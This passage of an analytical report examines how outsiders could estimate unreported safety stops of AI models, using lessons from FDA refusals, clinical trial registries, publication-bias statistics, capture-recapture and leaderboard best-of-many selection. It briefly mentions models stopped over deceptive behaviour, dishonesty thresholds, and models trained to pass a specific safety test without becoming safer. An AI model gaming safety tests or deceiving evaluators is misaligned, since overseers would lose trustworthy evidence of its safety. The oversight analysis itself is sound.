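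His comparison also shows that regulators often disagreed about these drugs. The FDA approved seven of the 15, in at least four cases on evidence similar to what Health Canada had seen. The EMA approved six of the ten it reviewed. These figures overstate how often regulators disagree in general, because Lexchin started from drugs that had failed in Canada and left out the 257 that passed. Still, a public refusal doesn't prove that a drug was dangerous, since another regulator may consider that refusal a false alarm. A full list of stopped AI models would leave the same doubt about each one.

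### Where the comparison fails

The FDA is an outside authority, and a company can't legally sell a new drug without its approval. AI companies mostly judge their own models, which makes their decisions less independent and also harder to count. Chahal and Lurie could measure what drug companies had left out because the FDA held a separate and complete set of files. If an AI company stops a release over safety but doesn't record it, or records it as a commercial delay, there is usually no second set of files to check against. Outside testers and government institutes have records only of the models that companies let them see.

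Drug companies also file a formal application for a particular drug on a particular date, so everyone agrees on what to count. AI companies can keep changing a model until the day they release it, and they don't have to register it with an outside office first. After a bad test, a company could decide that the version it tested had never been a serious candidate, and its refusal rate would fall without any change in its conduct.

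A refused drug may not be dangerous. The FDA expects the company to show that its drug should be approved, so it can refuse a drug because evidence is missing, the drug doesn't seem to work, or the factory isn't up to standard. The 4% refusal rate therefore can't be used to estimate how many AI models are dangerous or how many a good gatekeeper would stop.

The disclosure rates are more relevant, but they may not hold for AI companies. A refusal is nearly always bad news for a drug company, whereas stopping a model is sometimes good publicity for an AI company, so AI companies might announce more than 16% of their stops. The drug figures may be a better guide to stops over deceptive behaviour. However, drug companies knew that the FDA had a full account of each refusal and might publish it, while an AI company that keeps quiet about a stopped model often doesn't face that risk.

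The closest parallel to an AI company's private decision may be a drug company's decision to abandon a drug after disappointing trials, without ever applying to a regulator. Companies abandon many drugs this way, and even the FDA's complete list of refused applications would leave them out.

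## How trial registries exposed unreported results

The FDA's files on refused drugs begin when a company applies for approval. Companies run clinical trials for years before that, and for a long time they could publish the successful ones and say nothing about the rest. Researchers have since measured how many results go unreported. The best of this research starts from a list of studies compiled before anyone knew the results. The researchers look for a published report of each study and compare it with the original plan.

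Trials that never appeared in a medical journal are truncated, because a search of the journals gives no sign that they exist. A registry compiled in advance turns them into censored cases, because readers can see that the trials took place but not what the results were. To learn whether bad results go missing more often than good ones, researchers also need the missing results from another source, such as a regulator's files or the people who ran the studies.

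### Antidepressant trials

A company that wants to sell a drug in the United States must tell the FDA in advance which trials it will rely on and how it will measure and analyse their results. It must then report the results using those methods and hand over the raw data. That makes it hard to hide a disappointing trial from the agency, or to replace the planned measure of success with a more flattering one.

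*Selective Publication of Antidepressant Trials and Its Influence on Apparent Efficacy* (Turner, Matthews and colleagues, 2008) compared the FDA's reviews of 12 approved antidepressants with the published articles. The reviews covered 74 trials with 12,564 patients. The FDA had judged some trials questionable, mostly because they found no significant effect on the main measure but did on several others.

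| FDA's judgement | Trials | Article agreed with the FDA | Article presented the trial as positive anyway | No article |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | 38 | 37 | 0 | 1 |
| Questionable | 12 | 0 | 6 | 6 |
| Negative | 24 | 3 | 5 | 16 |
| Total | 74 | 40 | 11 | 23 |

A doctor who read every article would have seen 51 trials, 48 of which (94%) seemed to show that the drug worked. According to the FDA, only 38 of the 74 trials (51%) had shown this. In the trials behind the 11 articles that contradicted the FDA, the result on the planned main measure wasn't statistically significant. Nine of the articles left that result out, and the other two gave more prominence to a more favorable one.

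The articles also made the drugs look stronger. The average gap between the drug and placebo groups was 0.31 standard deviations in the FDA's data and 0.41 in the journals, an exaggeration of about a third. The published trials averaged 0.37 in the FDA's data, so roughly 0.06 of the difference came from missing trials and 0.04 from the way the articles presented their results. The 0.31 average is still clearly above zero, so the drugs had a modest effect even without the exaggeration from selective reporting.

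Knowing the number of trials would not have been enough to correct the record. A reader who knew that 74 trials existed, took the published articles at face value, and assumed nothing about the 23 unpublished trials would have calculated that between 48 and 71 trials were positive, or 65% to 96%. The true figure, 51%, is below that range because 11 of the articles misleadingly reported positive results. Bounds on AI models would fail in the same way if system cards described the released models too favourably.

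Turner and colleagues couldn't tell whether companies had failed to submit the missing trials or journals had rejected them. The FDA had approved all 12 drugs in the study, so it leaves out trials of drugs that companies abandoned. Those trials may have been even less likely to be published.

Turner later repeated the exercise with a different team. *Selective publication of antidepressant trials and its influence on apparent efficacy* (Turner, Cipriani and colleagues, 2022) examined 30 trials of four drugs approved between 2008 and 2013. All 15 positive trials were reported accurately in journals. Of the 15 negative trials, seven were reported accurately and six were not published in journals. The company behind the other two combined them in one article, which reached a positive result partly by departing from the original plan for handling patients who dropped out.

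Journals reported 47% of the newer negative trials accurately, compared with 11% of the older ones. (The 2022 paper counts four of 37 older trials as accurately reported and the 2008 paper counts three of 36, which makes little difference.) The exaggeration of the drugs' effect fell from 0.10 to 0.05. As a share of the true effect, it fell less, from about a third to a fifth, because the newer drugs were weaker. When the researchers included only doses that the FDA had clearly approved, the exaggeration disappeared.

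The improvement is encouraging but is based on very few drugs. Five of the six unpublished trials tested one drug, vilazodone, and the two newest drugs had no missing or misreported trials. A different decision at one company could have changed the result considerably.

### Experiments that nobody wrote up

Selective reporting also occurs in research where no company has a product to sell. *Publication Bias in the Social Sciences* (Franco, Malhotra and Simonovits, 2014) followed 221 experiments run between 2002 and 2012 through a programme funded by the US National Science Foundation. Researchers apply to the programme to test an idea on a representative sample of American adults, for instance by wording a survey question in two different ways. Reviewers assess each proposal before the experiment and require a large enough sample, so poor design probably doesn't explain the missing results.

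In 48 of the experiments, most or all of the researchers' hypotheses failed. The researchers published ten of these, wrote up another seven without publishing them, and never wrote up the other 31. Of the 91 experiments with strong results, they published 56 and failed to write up only four.

Once a paper was written, its result made little difference to whether it was published. Ten of the 17 papers with null results were published (59%), as were 56 of the 87 with strong results (64%). Most of the selection therefore happened before journals were involved, though researchers may have been anticipating journals' decisions. When Franco and colleagues asked why papers were missing, 26 researchers gave detailed answers. Fifteen believed that null results had no chance of publication, and nine had moved on to other work. The other two had eventually published papers supporting their original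 hypotheses, using smaller and less representative samples.

The figures depend on how researchers described their own results, but a check showed that the pattern would hold even if misclassification were very frequent. Most of these researchers had lost interest in work that seemed to lead nowhere and weren't concealing anything. Staff at an AI company may have just as little reason to write a public report on a model they have abandoned, because there is no launch to prepare for. We should therefore expect most stopped models to go unreported, even at a company with nothing to hide.

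### How registration became compulsory

A trial registry publicly lists trials before their results are known. A 1997 US law led to the largest registry, ClinicalTrials.gov, which opened in 2000. An entry describes a trial's purpose and design and names its primary outcome, the main result investigators will use to judge the treatment.

Few investigators registered their trials at first. In 2004 a committee of leading medical journal editors announced that their journals would publish only trials registered in advance. The rule took effect in 2005, and the registration rate rose by 73% in five months that year, according to Turner and colleagues.

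Congress then passed the FDA Amendments Act of 2007, which made registration a legal duty for many trials and required sponsors to post their results. Regulations later filled in the details. The duty effectively applied to all covered trials only from January 2018, according to the Bennett Institute's *Who's sharing their clinical trial results?*, a website where Oxford researchers track compliance. By contrast, the editors had changed investigators' behaviour within about a year.

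### What registration changed

Kaplan and Irvin (2015), in *Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased*, examined 55 large trials of drugs and dietary supplements funded by the US National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute. Of the 30 trials published before 2000, 17 (57%) found a significant benefit on the primary outcome. Of the 25 published from 2000 onwards, only two (8%) did. Investigators had registered all the later trials before publication and none of the earlier ones.

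Nearly all trials of this size are published, so unpublished failures can't explain the difference. Kaplan and Irvin suspect that investigators used to measure many outcomes and then present the most successful one as their main result. In 12 of the 25 later trials, the treatment significantly improved an outcome other than the primary one. If those investigators had been free to choose their primary outcome afterwards, about half of the later trials could have reported a success, a share similar to that of the earlier trials.

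Kaplan and Irvin tested some other explanations. The share of trials using placebos had barely changed, so a shift to comparing treatments with effective drugs, which is a harder test, probably wasn't the cause. Researchers also do not seem to have run out of good drugs, because regulators had already approved all the treatments.

Other explanations are harder to dismiss. Ordinary heart care kept improving, so a new treatment had less to add. The agency was also directly involved in nearly 80% of the later trials, whereas outside investigators had initiated most of the earlier ones. Since no trial before 2000 was on the registry and every later one was, the comparison can't separate the effect of registration from the effects of anything else that changed around the same time. Kaplan and Irvin acknowledge that they haven't shown cause and effect.

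Eighteen of the 25 later trials had received funding before 2000, when the registry opened, so investigators must have registered them after work had begun. They had to name a primary outcome before they published, but some may already have seen part of their data. Registration may well have made these investigators more honest, but the fall from 57% to 8% is weaker evidence of this than it appears.

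*Nonregistration, Discontinuation, and Nonpublication of Randomized Trials* (Speich, Taji Heravi and colleagues, 2025) measures how often results become public for trials approved by ethics committees in Switzerland, the UK, Germany and Canada. Investigators need this approval before they enrol patients, so the committees' files include trials that never reached a registry. Results eventually became public for 59% of trials approved between 2000 and 2003. After eight and a half years, results were public for 82% of trials approved in 2012 and 80% of those approved in 2016. Reporting improved as registration spread, but it did not improve further between the 2012 and 2016 groups.

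Companies made results public for 92% of their 2016 trials, compared with 66% for trials without a commercial sponsor, such as those run by universities and hospitals. Much of the difference came from the registries, where companies had posted results for 85% of their trials and other sponsors for 10%. The study can't show why, but companies deal with regulators constantly and may have staff dedicated to meeting reporting deadlines. A commercial motive evidently doesn't prevent companies from reporting bad results once reporting is routine.

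Eighteen of the 347 trials approved in 2016 were unregistered and had no published results, so someone relying on registries and journals would not have known about them.

### Late results and switched outcomes

US law generally gives sponsors one year after a trial's completion to post results on ClinicalTrials.gov. On 30 March 2026, the FDA sent reminders to more than 2,200 companies and researchers about over 3,000 trials that seemed to lack them. Clinical Leader (2026) reports that the agency's analysis found results missing for 29.6% of eligible studies. Foley & Lardner's *Clinical Trial Transparency Enforcement* (2026) notes that this figure covers studies the agency considered "highly likely" to be subject to the law, so it is an estimate, not a count of proven violations. Some sponsors who received reminders may have submitted results that had not yet passed the registry's quality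 check.

Results that are posted also tend to be late. *Changes in evidence used for FDA Novel Drug Approvals* (Kaplan, 2026) catalogued 6,763 studies linked to drugs approved between 2016 and 2024 and found that the average time to posting exceeded the one-year limit. A few very late trials can raise an average, and sponsors can sometimes lawfully delay posting.

The FDA can fine a sponsor up to $10,000 a day, but it has been slow to use that power. By 2022 the government had left more than $5 billion in potential fines uncollected, according to Turner and colleagues, who blame a lack of political will. Russo (2026) reports in *FDA issues noncompliance letters to 2 biotechs over lack of trial data* that the agency's most recent formal letters of noncompliance went to Duchesnay and Addex in October 2026.

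A trial can also be published on time but report a different primary outcome from the one its investigators registered. *Comparison of registered and published primary outcomes in randomized controlled trials* (Mathieu et al., 2009) examined 323 trials in leading journals, three years after the editors' rule took effect. Of these, 89 had no registry entry, and only 147 had one that predated the end of the trial and clearly named a primary outcome. In 46 of those 147 (31%), the published primary outcomes differed from the registered ones. The researchers could work out the effect of the change in 23 cases, and in 19 of those it favoured a statistically significant result.

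Six years later, an Oxford team checked new trials as they came out. *COMPare* (Goldacre, Drysdale and colleagues, 2019) covered all 67 trials that five of the most prestigious medical journals published over six weeks in late 2015. The team compared each article with the investigators' original plan or registry entry and sent the journal a letter of correction when the two differed without explanation.

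The team sent letters about 58 of the trials. Articles correctly reported 76% of the planned primary outcomes but only 55% of the secondary ones. They also included 365 new outcomes that were not identified as additions to the plan. Changing an outcome is often legitimate, and the team accepted any change that was declared in the article.

The count of 58 letters may overstate the problem, because one undeclared secondary outcome was enough to trigger a letter. The team didn't judge whether the changes would mislead a doctor. By a stricter measure, 13 of the 67 articles (19%) omitted at least one primary outcome, which is still a lot for journals that had publicly endorsed rules against it.

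Journals published 23 of the letters. The *New England Journal of Medicine* and *JAMA* rejected every one they received, and *The Lancet* took an average of 150 days to print those it accepted. The registry had made the switching detectable, but a team still had to spend one to seven hours checking each trial, and several editors then defended the articles.

### Trials that stopped early

Stopped trials are the closest parallel in medicine to stopped AI models. *Prevalence, Characteristics, and Publication of Discontinued Randomized Trials* (Kasenda, von Elm and colleagues, 2014) followed 1,017 trials that ethics committees in Switzerland, Germany and Canada approved between 2000 and 2003. Investigators stopped 253 of them early, about a quarter, and told the ethics committees about only 96 of those. For 72 of the stopped trials, the researchers learned that the trial had stopped only by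 asking the investigators.

The table shows the four most common known reasons. A trial stops for futility when it has become unlikely to show that the treatment works.

| Reason for stopping | Trials | Ethics committee's files recorded the stop | Full journal article |
|---|---|---|---|
| Too few patients | 101 | 24 | 40 |
| Administrative reasons, including company strategy | 39 | 15 | 8 |
| Futility | 37 | 16 | 18 |
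| Harm to patients | 24 | 13 | 12 |

Half of the trials that stopped because of harm never became a full journal article, and in 11 of the 24 cases the committee that had approved the trial had no record of the stop. Investigators stopped nine trials early because the treatment was clearly working, and published all nine. About 55% of all stopped trials remained unpublished, compared with 34% of completed ones.

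Most of these trials began before the editors' rule, and later figures are better for trials stopped because of harm or futility. In Speich and colleagues' sample from 2016, results were public for five of the six trials stopped for harm and all 12 stopped for futility. But investigators had still stopped 31% of trials early, and more than half of those stopped for organisational or strategic reasons had no public results. *The scientific chaos phase of the great pandemic*, a study of early COVID-19 research, found no stated reason for about 40% of the discontinued trials.

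Trials that stop early usually do so for reasons other than a dangerous drug. Williams, Tse and colleagues (2015), in *Terminated Trials in the ClinicalTrials.gov Results Database*, examined 905 trials that ended early and had posted results, and found that 68% had stopped for reasons other than the data they had collected. A count of dropped AI models that left out the reasons would likewise mix models dropped for business reasons with models dropped for safety.

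### The conditions for a working registry

Where trial reporting has worked well, it has had a list fixed in advance, a defined unit to count, a duty to report every outcome, someone who checked, and a penalty for failing to report. AI evaluation has parts of some of these.

The FDA's record of antidepressant trials was reliable because companies had to declare each trial before they knew how it would turn out. There is no such public list of candidate AI models. China's public register of AI services includes only those that passed review, so it isn't a substitute. Companies may have the beginnings of a list in private. OpenAI, for instance, now calls for safety documentation before it continues a reinforcement learning run on a frontier model, which should leave dated records long before any release decision.

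A clinical trial is fairly easy to count because it has a written plan, an ethics approval and a first patient. Researchers still need conventions for awkward cases. Kasenda and colleagues generally counted a trial with recruitment problems as discontinued if it had enrolled less than 90% of its planned patients. AI companies have no agreed unit to count. Nobody outside Anthropic can say whether the early snapshot of Claude Opus 4 was a candidate, and Google and its critics disagreed about whether the updated Deep Think needed its own evaluation.

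Trial investigators must name their outcomes first and report on all of them later. AI companies do something similar when they publish a numerical threshold in advance, as xAI did with its limit for dishonesty. But safety frameworks usually name areas of risk, not every test a model will take. A reader of a system card therefore can't tell whether the company ran other tests and left out the results.

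Goldacre and colleagues could check trials without anyone's permission because the plans and registry entries were public. The Midas Project similarly checks AI companies' promises, but only against models it knows about. The outside assessors now working inside OpenAI can see unreleased models, but their agreements restrict what they can publish. The auditors that six companies have promised to hire could check an internal list of candidate models, if the companies keep one and let the auditors see it.

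Penalties in medicine have worked best when they were close to automatic. A drug company has to report its trials to the FDA to win approval, and after 2005 investigators who didn't register a trial risked being unable to publish it in a leading journal. Fines depend on an official deciding to impose them, and sponsors have been able to ignore the threat for years. An AI company that says nothing about a stopped model doesn't break California's reporting rule, so there is nothing to fine it for. In most countries it also doesn't need a regulator's approval to launch its next model, so outsiders have little they can withhold from it.

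## Estimating unreported stops from the reports that exist

When outsiders have no advance list of studies or candidate models, statisticians can try to infer what is missing from patterns in published work. Their methods use assumptions in place of the list, and these mostly fail for AI models.

### Rosenthal's fail-safe number

In 1979 the psychologist Robert Rosenthal named the "file drawer problem", the worry that researchers publish only their successful studies and file away the rest. He proposed a quick check for a reviewer who combines several published studies and finds an effect. The reviewer calculates how many unpublished studies showing no effect it would take to make the combined result statistically insignificant.

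The inputs are the studies' z-scores. A z-score is the estimated effect divided by its standard error, so a treatment that does nothing produces z-scores that average zero, and only 5% of them exceed 1.645. For *k* published studies, Fragkos, Tsagris and Frangos (2014), in *Publication Bias in Meta-Analysis*, give the formula as

$$N=\frac{(\text{sum of the } z\text{-scores})^2}{1.645^2}-k$$

Ten studies with z-scores of 2 have a fail-safe number of about 138. Rosenthal suggested that reviewers needn't worry much if the number was above 5*k* + 10, which is 60 here. The check is easy, and it was still among the most common in psychology and ecology when Fragkos and colleagues wrote.

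The main flaw in Rosenthal's fail-safe number is that it assumes the hidden studies average exactly zero. Scargle (1999), in *The "File-Drawer" Problem in Scientific Inference*, imagines 1,000 studies of an effect that doesn't exist. Researchers publish the 50 with the highest z-scores, which average 2.06, and file the other 950. The filed studies average about −0.11 because the highest scores have been removed, and this is just enough to cancel the published ones. But a reviewer who applied Rosenthal's formula to the 50 published studies would get a fail-safe number of about 3,900. That is 15 times what his rule requires, so the reviewer would declare the result safe from unpublished studies even though the effect doesn't exist.

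The assumption that hidden results are neutral on average is even worse for AI, because companies stop candidates whose results are bad. Averaging also makes little sense here, since 20 safe releases don't cancel out one dangerous model. Even in its original setting, the formula gives the number of hidden studies that would overturn a conclusion, not the number that exist.

### Selection models

A selection model describes how a study's chance of publication depends on its result. Larry Hedges and other statisticians developed such models from the 1980s onwards. *Identification of and correction for publication bias* (Andrews and Kasy, 2017) shows when researchers can estimate this relationship from data without assuming its form in advance.

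Suppose a journal publishes every statistically significant result and a tenth of the others. Out of 1,000 studies of a useless treatment, about 50 will be significant by luck. The journal publishes those 50 and 95 of the other 950, so 34% of its articles report a significant effect, although only 5% of the studies found one. In general, if *p*(*x*) is the chance that a study with result *x* is published, and θ is the true effect, then

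$$f(x\mid\theta,\text{published})=\frac{p(x)}{E[p(X)\mid\theta]}\,f(x\mid\theta)$$

The last term is how often result *x* would occur among all studies. The fraction is that result's chance of publication divided by the average chance. In the example the average is 0.145, so significant results are about 6.9 times (1/0.145) as common in the journal as among all studies.

Correcting the distortion requires knowing *p*(*x*), and one way to estimate it is to repeat the published studies. If an original study and its replication use the same method and sample size, their results are two draws from the same distribution. Without selection, pairs in which only the original is significant should be as common as pairs in which only the replication is. If the first kind is ten times as common, significant results were ten times as likely to be published. Andrews and Kasy applied a version of this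 method to large replication projects in experimental economics and psychology, and estimated that significant results were more than 30 times as likely to be published as insignificant ones.

Differences in precision can serve the same purpose. If large and small studies examine similar effects, the small studies' results should differ only in having more random scatter. When insignificant results seem to be missing from the small studies, the gap reveals the selection. With this method, Andrews and Kasy found that studies reporting a significant loss of jobs from minimum wages were about three times as likely to be published as studies with insignificant results. In research on deworming children, insignificant results seemed more likely to be included, but the estimate was uncertain enough to be consistent with no selection.

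Both methods estimate only how likely one kind of result is to be published relative to another. If journals had thrown away half of all papers at random, there would be fewer published results, but the mix would look the same. A selection model can therefore show that one kind of result is 30 times as likely to appear as another without showing how many results are missing. In AI gatekeeping, the equivalent number is how many stops went unreported, which is what outsiders most want to know.

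A stopped candidate is an even harder case, because its chance of getting an ordinary system card is practically zero. The formula works by reweighting results that are rare in the record, so it can't recover results that never appear. A researcher could assume that candidates' risk scores follow a bell curve, fit the curve to the released models and estimate how many candidates lie beyond the cut-off. That estimate would depend on the curve's assumed shape beyond the cut-off, where there are no data.

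Selection models could be more useful for finding out whether companies report their luckiest test runs on models they do release. Outside testers' results would serve as replications, but only if they repeated the same test. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (Reed, McCaslin and Righetti, 2025) describes how OpenAI tested o3 on virology questions that had one right answer to pick. The model scored 59%, the same as its predecessor o1. SecureBio, which created the test, later used its recommended format, in which the model has to find every correct answer. In that format, o3 scored 44% and o1 scored 35%. Anyone who treated SecureBio's run as a replication would conclude that OpenAI had overstated o3's ability by 15 points, when the harder format could explain the drop. The easier format had also hidden o3's improvement over o1.

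The method that uses differences in precision is hard to apply because many evaluations come without a margin of error. *EvalSafetyGap* (Ulurmak and Kurban, 2026) cites a review of 445 articles about AI benchmarks (standard tests for comparing models), only 16% of which used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. Companies also have good reason to run their longest and most careful evaluations on their most capable models, so large and small tests wouldn't be measuring similar risks.

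### Results just on the right side of a threshold

If people select or adjust results to pass a threshold, too many should land just on the passing side. A caliper test compares the number of results in two narrow bands of equal width, one on each side of the threshold. Without selection or adjustment, the counts should be roughly equal. If 30 results just pass and 10 just fail, the imbalance is very unlikely to be luck, since a fair coin gives 30 or more heads in 40 tosses only about once in 900 tries. If selective publication is the only cause, Andrews and Kasy's formula implies that results that just pass are about three times as likely to be published as those that just fail.

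People can also pass a threshold without leaving this pattern. *Does p-Hacking Mitigate or Exacerbate the Effects of Publication Bias?* (Cai, Pernoud and Xu, 2026) distinguishes slow from fast p-hacking, two ways researchers obtain significant results. Slow p-hacking means making many small choices, such as which outliers to drop, until the result just passes. Fast p-hacking means repeating the whole study until one attempt succeeds, and that attempt may pass by a wide margin. Caliper tests are designed to detect the slow kind. An AI company that adjusted its grading rules until a model barely passed would be doing something similar to slow p-hacking. If it tested ten quite different versions and reported the best, its scores need not bunch just above the threshold.

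The amount of bunching is also a poor guide to how misleading a set of results is. When journals reject nearly all statistically insignificant results, only studies with large estimates are published. Slow p-hacking adds studies that barely reach significance, which can bring the published average closer to the truth. Cai and colleagues estimate that p-hacking may have removed up to 54% of the bias in research on behavioural nudges, but increased it by 27% in research on development aid.

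xAI's Grok 4.1 Thinking, which scored 49% against the company's 50% limit for dishonesty, looks like a case for a caliper test. But one result is no evidence of a pattern, because an honest score close to the limit would fall just below it about half the time. Even if every score near a threshold passed, a researcher would need five of them before the odds against luck exceeded 20 to 1.

It would be hard to collect even five comparable scores. Many thresholds, including OpenAI's for biology, are descriptions rather than numbers, so no score can fall just below them. Reed and colleagues examined three of the most detailed model reports from spring 2025, by OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, and found that none stated concretely what results would have shown its conclusions about chemical and biological capabilities wrong. Tests also change between models and companies. Ulurmak and Kurban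 note that organisations differ in how many attempts they allow an attacker and in who or what judges the answers, so the same score can mean different things.

Reported scores are harder to interpret when companies repair models that fail. Suppose a company improves each model that fails a safety test and retests it until it passes. If the company stops as soon as each model passes, the reported scores will bunch just inside the limit, even though the gatekeeping worked as intended. The scores would bunch in the same way if engineers had trained the models to pass that particular test without making them safer. A caliper test, which compares the number of scores just on either side of the limit, can't distinguish between these explanations. A new test that the engineers had never seen could, because only models that had become safer should also do well on it.

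### Counting with two incomplete lists

Ecologists estimate the number of fish in a lake by catching some, marking them, releasing them and fishing again. If two thirds of the second catch have marks, the first catch was probably about two thirds of all the fish. This method, called capture-recapture, also works with lists of names or events.

Suppose company statements list eight stopped AI models, and reports by journalists and outside evaluators list six. Four are on both lists. The company statements therefore include four of the six stops that others found, or two thirds. If they include two thirds of all stops, the total is

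$$\frac{8\times 6}{4}=12$$

The two lists together name ten different models, so the estimate implies that two more are unknown.

The calculation assumes that appearing on one list doesn't make a stop more likely to appear on the other. In practice, leaks prompt companies to make statements. Suppose the companies acknowledged two of the four shared cases only because reporters had found them first. Without those leaks, the company list would have six stops and the overlap would be two, giving an estimate of 6 × 6 / 2 = 18. The extra overlap therefore made the estimate of hidden stops too low. Reporters also write about companies' announcements. If they covered all eight announced stops as well as the two they found alone, the estimate would be 8 × 10 / 8 = 10, which implies that no stops are hidden.

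Some stops can't appear on either list. If staff abandon a model after an internal test and no outsider sees it, reporters and evaluators have nothing to report and the company has no reason to make a statement. If there were 20 such models in the example, the true total would be 32, but the estimate would still be 12. With three or more lists, statisticians can model some of the dependence between them, but they still can't count cases that have no chance of appearing on any list.

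The FDA's refuse-to-file letters provide a test of capture-recapture because their total is known. In the figures from Chahal and colleagues, companies had disclosed 16 letters and the FDA's approval files contained 29. Together these sources covered 37 letters, so eight were in both. Capture-recapture gives 16 × 29 / 8 = 58 letters, but the FDA had sent 103. The estimate is too low because letters in one source were more likely to be in the other. Companies had disclosed 28% of the letters in the approval files but only 11% of the rest. The estimate would have shown that some letters were in neither source, but it would have missed about two thirds of them.

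For AI, the estimate depends almost entirely on how the researcher draws up the lists. If the five main known cases are sorted by who disclosed them first, four go on the company list and one, GPT-6.1 Astra, goes on the press list. The lists don't overlap, so the formula divides by zero. If the researcher also counts later confirmations and news stories, nearly every case is on both lists and the estimate is about five. We therefore can't tell from these cases whether there are no hidden stops or hundreds.

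### Leaderboards and the best of ten

AI leaderboards, which rank models by test scores, provide the closest measured case of companies testing many versions and publishing one. On one such leaderboard, Chatbot Arena, a visitor types a request, sees answers from two unnamed models and votes for the better one. The site turns the votes into a score for each model.

Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) reported in *The Leaderboard Illusion* that Chatbot Arena let some companies test several versions of a model privately and publish only the best score. They found the hidden versions by asking unnamed models on the site who had made them, in about 5,900 comparisons between January and March 2025. Meta tested 27 private versions for the main leaderboard before it released Llama 4, and Google tested ten. Outsiders could count these versions only because the tests took place on a public website. Companies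 run most safety tests on their own computers, where outsiders can't count the versions tested.

Choosing the version with the best score favours versions that got lucky. If ten versions are equally good and their scores differ only through random noise, the highest score will on average be about 1.5 standard deviations above the true value. According to Singh and colleagues, the standard deviation of an Arena score after 3,000 votes is about 6.3 points, which gives the following gains from luck alone.

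| Identical versions tested | Average lead of the best score, in standard deviations | Average lead in Arena points |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.6 | 4 |
| 10 | 1.5 | 10 |
| 27 | 2.0 | 13 |
| 50 | 2.2 | 14 |

Singh and colleagues claimed much larger gains: about 50 points from testing 20 versions in the main text of their paper, but about 100 points from testing ten in a summary box. These figures come from a simulation in which the versions also differ in quality. In a small live test, two identical copies of one model scored 1,052 and 1,069, with four other models ranked between them, while two different versions of another model scored 1,059 and 1,097.

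LMArena, the operator, rejected the large figures. Its *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* puts the gain from 50 tests at about 11 points after 3,000 votes and says the gain disappears as new visitors vote. It also points out that the identical copies' scores were within each other's margins of error. LMArena's technical note, *Feedback on Figure 7*, objects that the simulated gain depends on the researchers' assumption about how much the versions differ, and that helping a company find its best model is part of a benchmark's purpose.

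Much of the disagreement is about what should count as a distortion. Suppose the true quality of ten versions varies with a standard deviation of 20 points, a value that Singh and colleagues use as an illustration. The best score will then be about 32 points above the average version, but only about 3 of those points are luck. The other 29 reflect a real difference in how much voters prefer that version. LMArena is right that the published score only slightly overstates the version's quality, but Singh and colleagues are also right that a company with ten tries has a large advantage over a company with one. Both sides had an interest in the outcome, since many of the paper's researchers worked for Cohere, whose models compete on the leaderboard that LMArena runs.

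Luck is a bigger concern for safety tests, because a company may test a model only once or a few times before release, and no new votes come in later to correct the score. If a company allows at most 15 unsafe answers on a test of 100 requests, a model that gives unsafe answers 20% of the time has about a 13% chance of passing. If the company tests ten equally unsafe versions, and their results are independent, the chance that at least one passes is about 75%. The system card could accurately report the passing version's score without mentioning the other nine.

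Related versions tend to make the same mistakes, so luck plays a smaller part when a company picks the best of them. Yang and Chen (2026), in *How Sensitive Are LLM Leaderboard Claims to Hidden Model Selection?*, calculate that 27 related versions can have the same effect as between 5 and 19 independent ones, depending on how similar they are. They also ask a more careful form of Rosenthal's question, which is how many hidden versions a company could have tested before its lead over a rival stopped being convincing. Of 394 leads between neighbouring models on another leaderboard, they found that 391 were too small to be convincing even if the company had tested no hidden versions. One of the other three failed once they allowed for three hidden versions. On a newer edition of the leaderboard, one lead remained convincing even when they allowed for 27. Yang and Chen state that this doesn't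 estimate how many versions a company actually tested.

When all the competing models are visible, researchers can correct for luck. Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues (2026), in *SOTA or Luck?*, did this for SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 programming tasks with results for 173 models. They repeatedly drew random samples of the tasks, ranked the models again and measured how far the winner's score on each sample exceeded its score on the full set. After scaling the result to the full test, they estimated that the two leaders' score of 79.2% was 0.9 points too high. More than half of the record-breaking improvements in 2025 were smaller than that. In a separate check on 14 benchmarks, they picked the winner using half of the tasks and scored it on the other half, and the correction cut the average error from 2.38 points to 0.73. The method needs every model's result on every task, so outsiders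 could apply it to a company's private versions only if the company shared those results.

### What today's record can support

None of these methods can estimate how many stops AI companies have left unreported, but some can already help outsiders judge released models. An outside tester can repeat a published safety test with the same questions, format and model version. If companies tend to report their luckiest runs, the repeated scores should be worse on average. A reader can also work out how many undisclosed attempts would make a reported pass unconvincing, as in the example of the ten unsafe versions. If the company says how many versions it tested, the reader can use that number instead of a guess.

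Caliper tests need many more cases. If scores near a threshold were twice as likely to fall just inside it as just outside, a researcher would need about 55 such scores for an 80% chance of detecting the imbalance. No company releases enough models to supply them soon, so researchers would have to pool results from several companies. Those companies would first have to adopt the same tests and numerical limits. Selection models would also need a large set of comparable retests.

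More cases alone wouldn't make capture-recapture reliable. Companies would still respond to leaks, reporters would still write about announcements, and models abandoned in private would still reach neither list. Researchers would need a source that recorded stops without relying on either list, such as an auditor with access to the company's internal files. If those files were complete, the auditor could count the stops instead of estimating them.

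## Using what happens after release to test gatekeeping

An auditor who counted every stopped model still wouldn't know how many of them were dangerous. Users may discover that a released model is harmful, but nobody learns what a stopped model would have done. Computer scientists call this the selective labels problem. A court finds out whether a defendant reoffends on bail only if a judge grants bail, and a bank finds out whether an applicant repays only if it makes the loan. D’Amour (2025), in *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions*, attributes the problem to data that come from the same decisions the evaluator is trying to improve on.

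### Judges who differ in strictness

Courts offer a partial solution because many assign cases to judges more or less at random. Suppose two judges each get 1,000 defendants. The strict judge releases 700, and 80 of them reoffend. Nobody knows how many of the other 300 would have reoffended, so the share of would-be reoffenders the strict judge jailed could be anywhere from zero to 79% (300 out of 380).

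The lenient judge releases 900 defendants, and 150 reoffend. Because defendants were assigned to judges at random, the two groups should contain about the same number of potential reoffenders. That number is between 150 and 250, depending on how many of the 100 people the lenient judge jailed would have reoffended. The strict judge released 80 potential reoffenders, and so jailed between 70 of 150 and 170 of 250. This narrows the range for the strict judge's sensitivity from 0–79% to 47–68%, without any new information about the people that judge jailed.

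In *The Selective Labels Problem* (2017), Lakkaraju and colleagues used differences between judges to compare human decisions with an algorithm's. Their method, called contraction, starts with the people the most lenient judge released, because their outcomes are known. In the example, the algorithm would pick the 200 riskiest of the 900 people the lenient judge released and jail them, leaving 700, the number the strict judge released. If 50 of those 700 had reoffended, the algorithm would have done better than the strict judge, who released 80 people who reoffended. The researchers tested the method on real data from health care, insurance and criminal justice.

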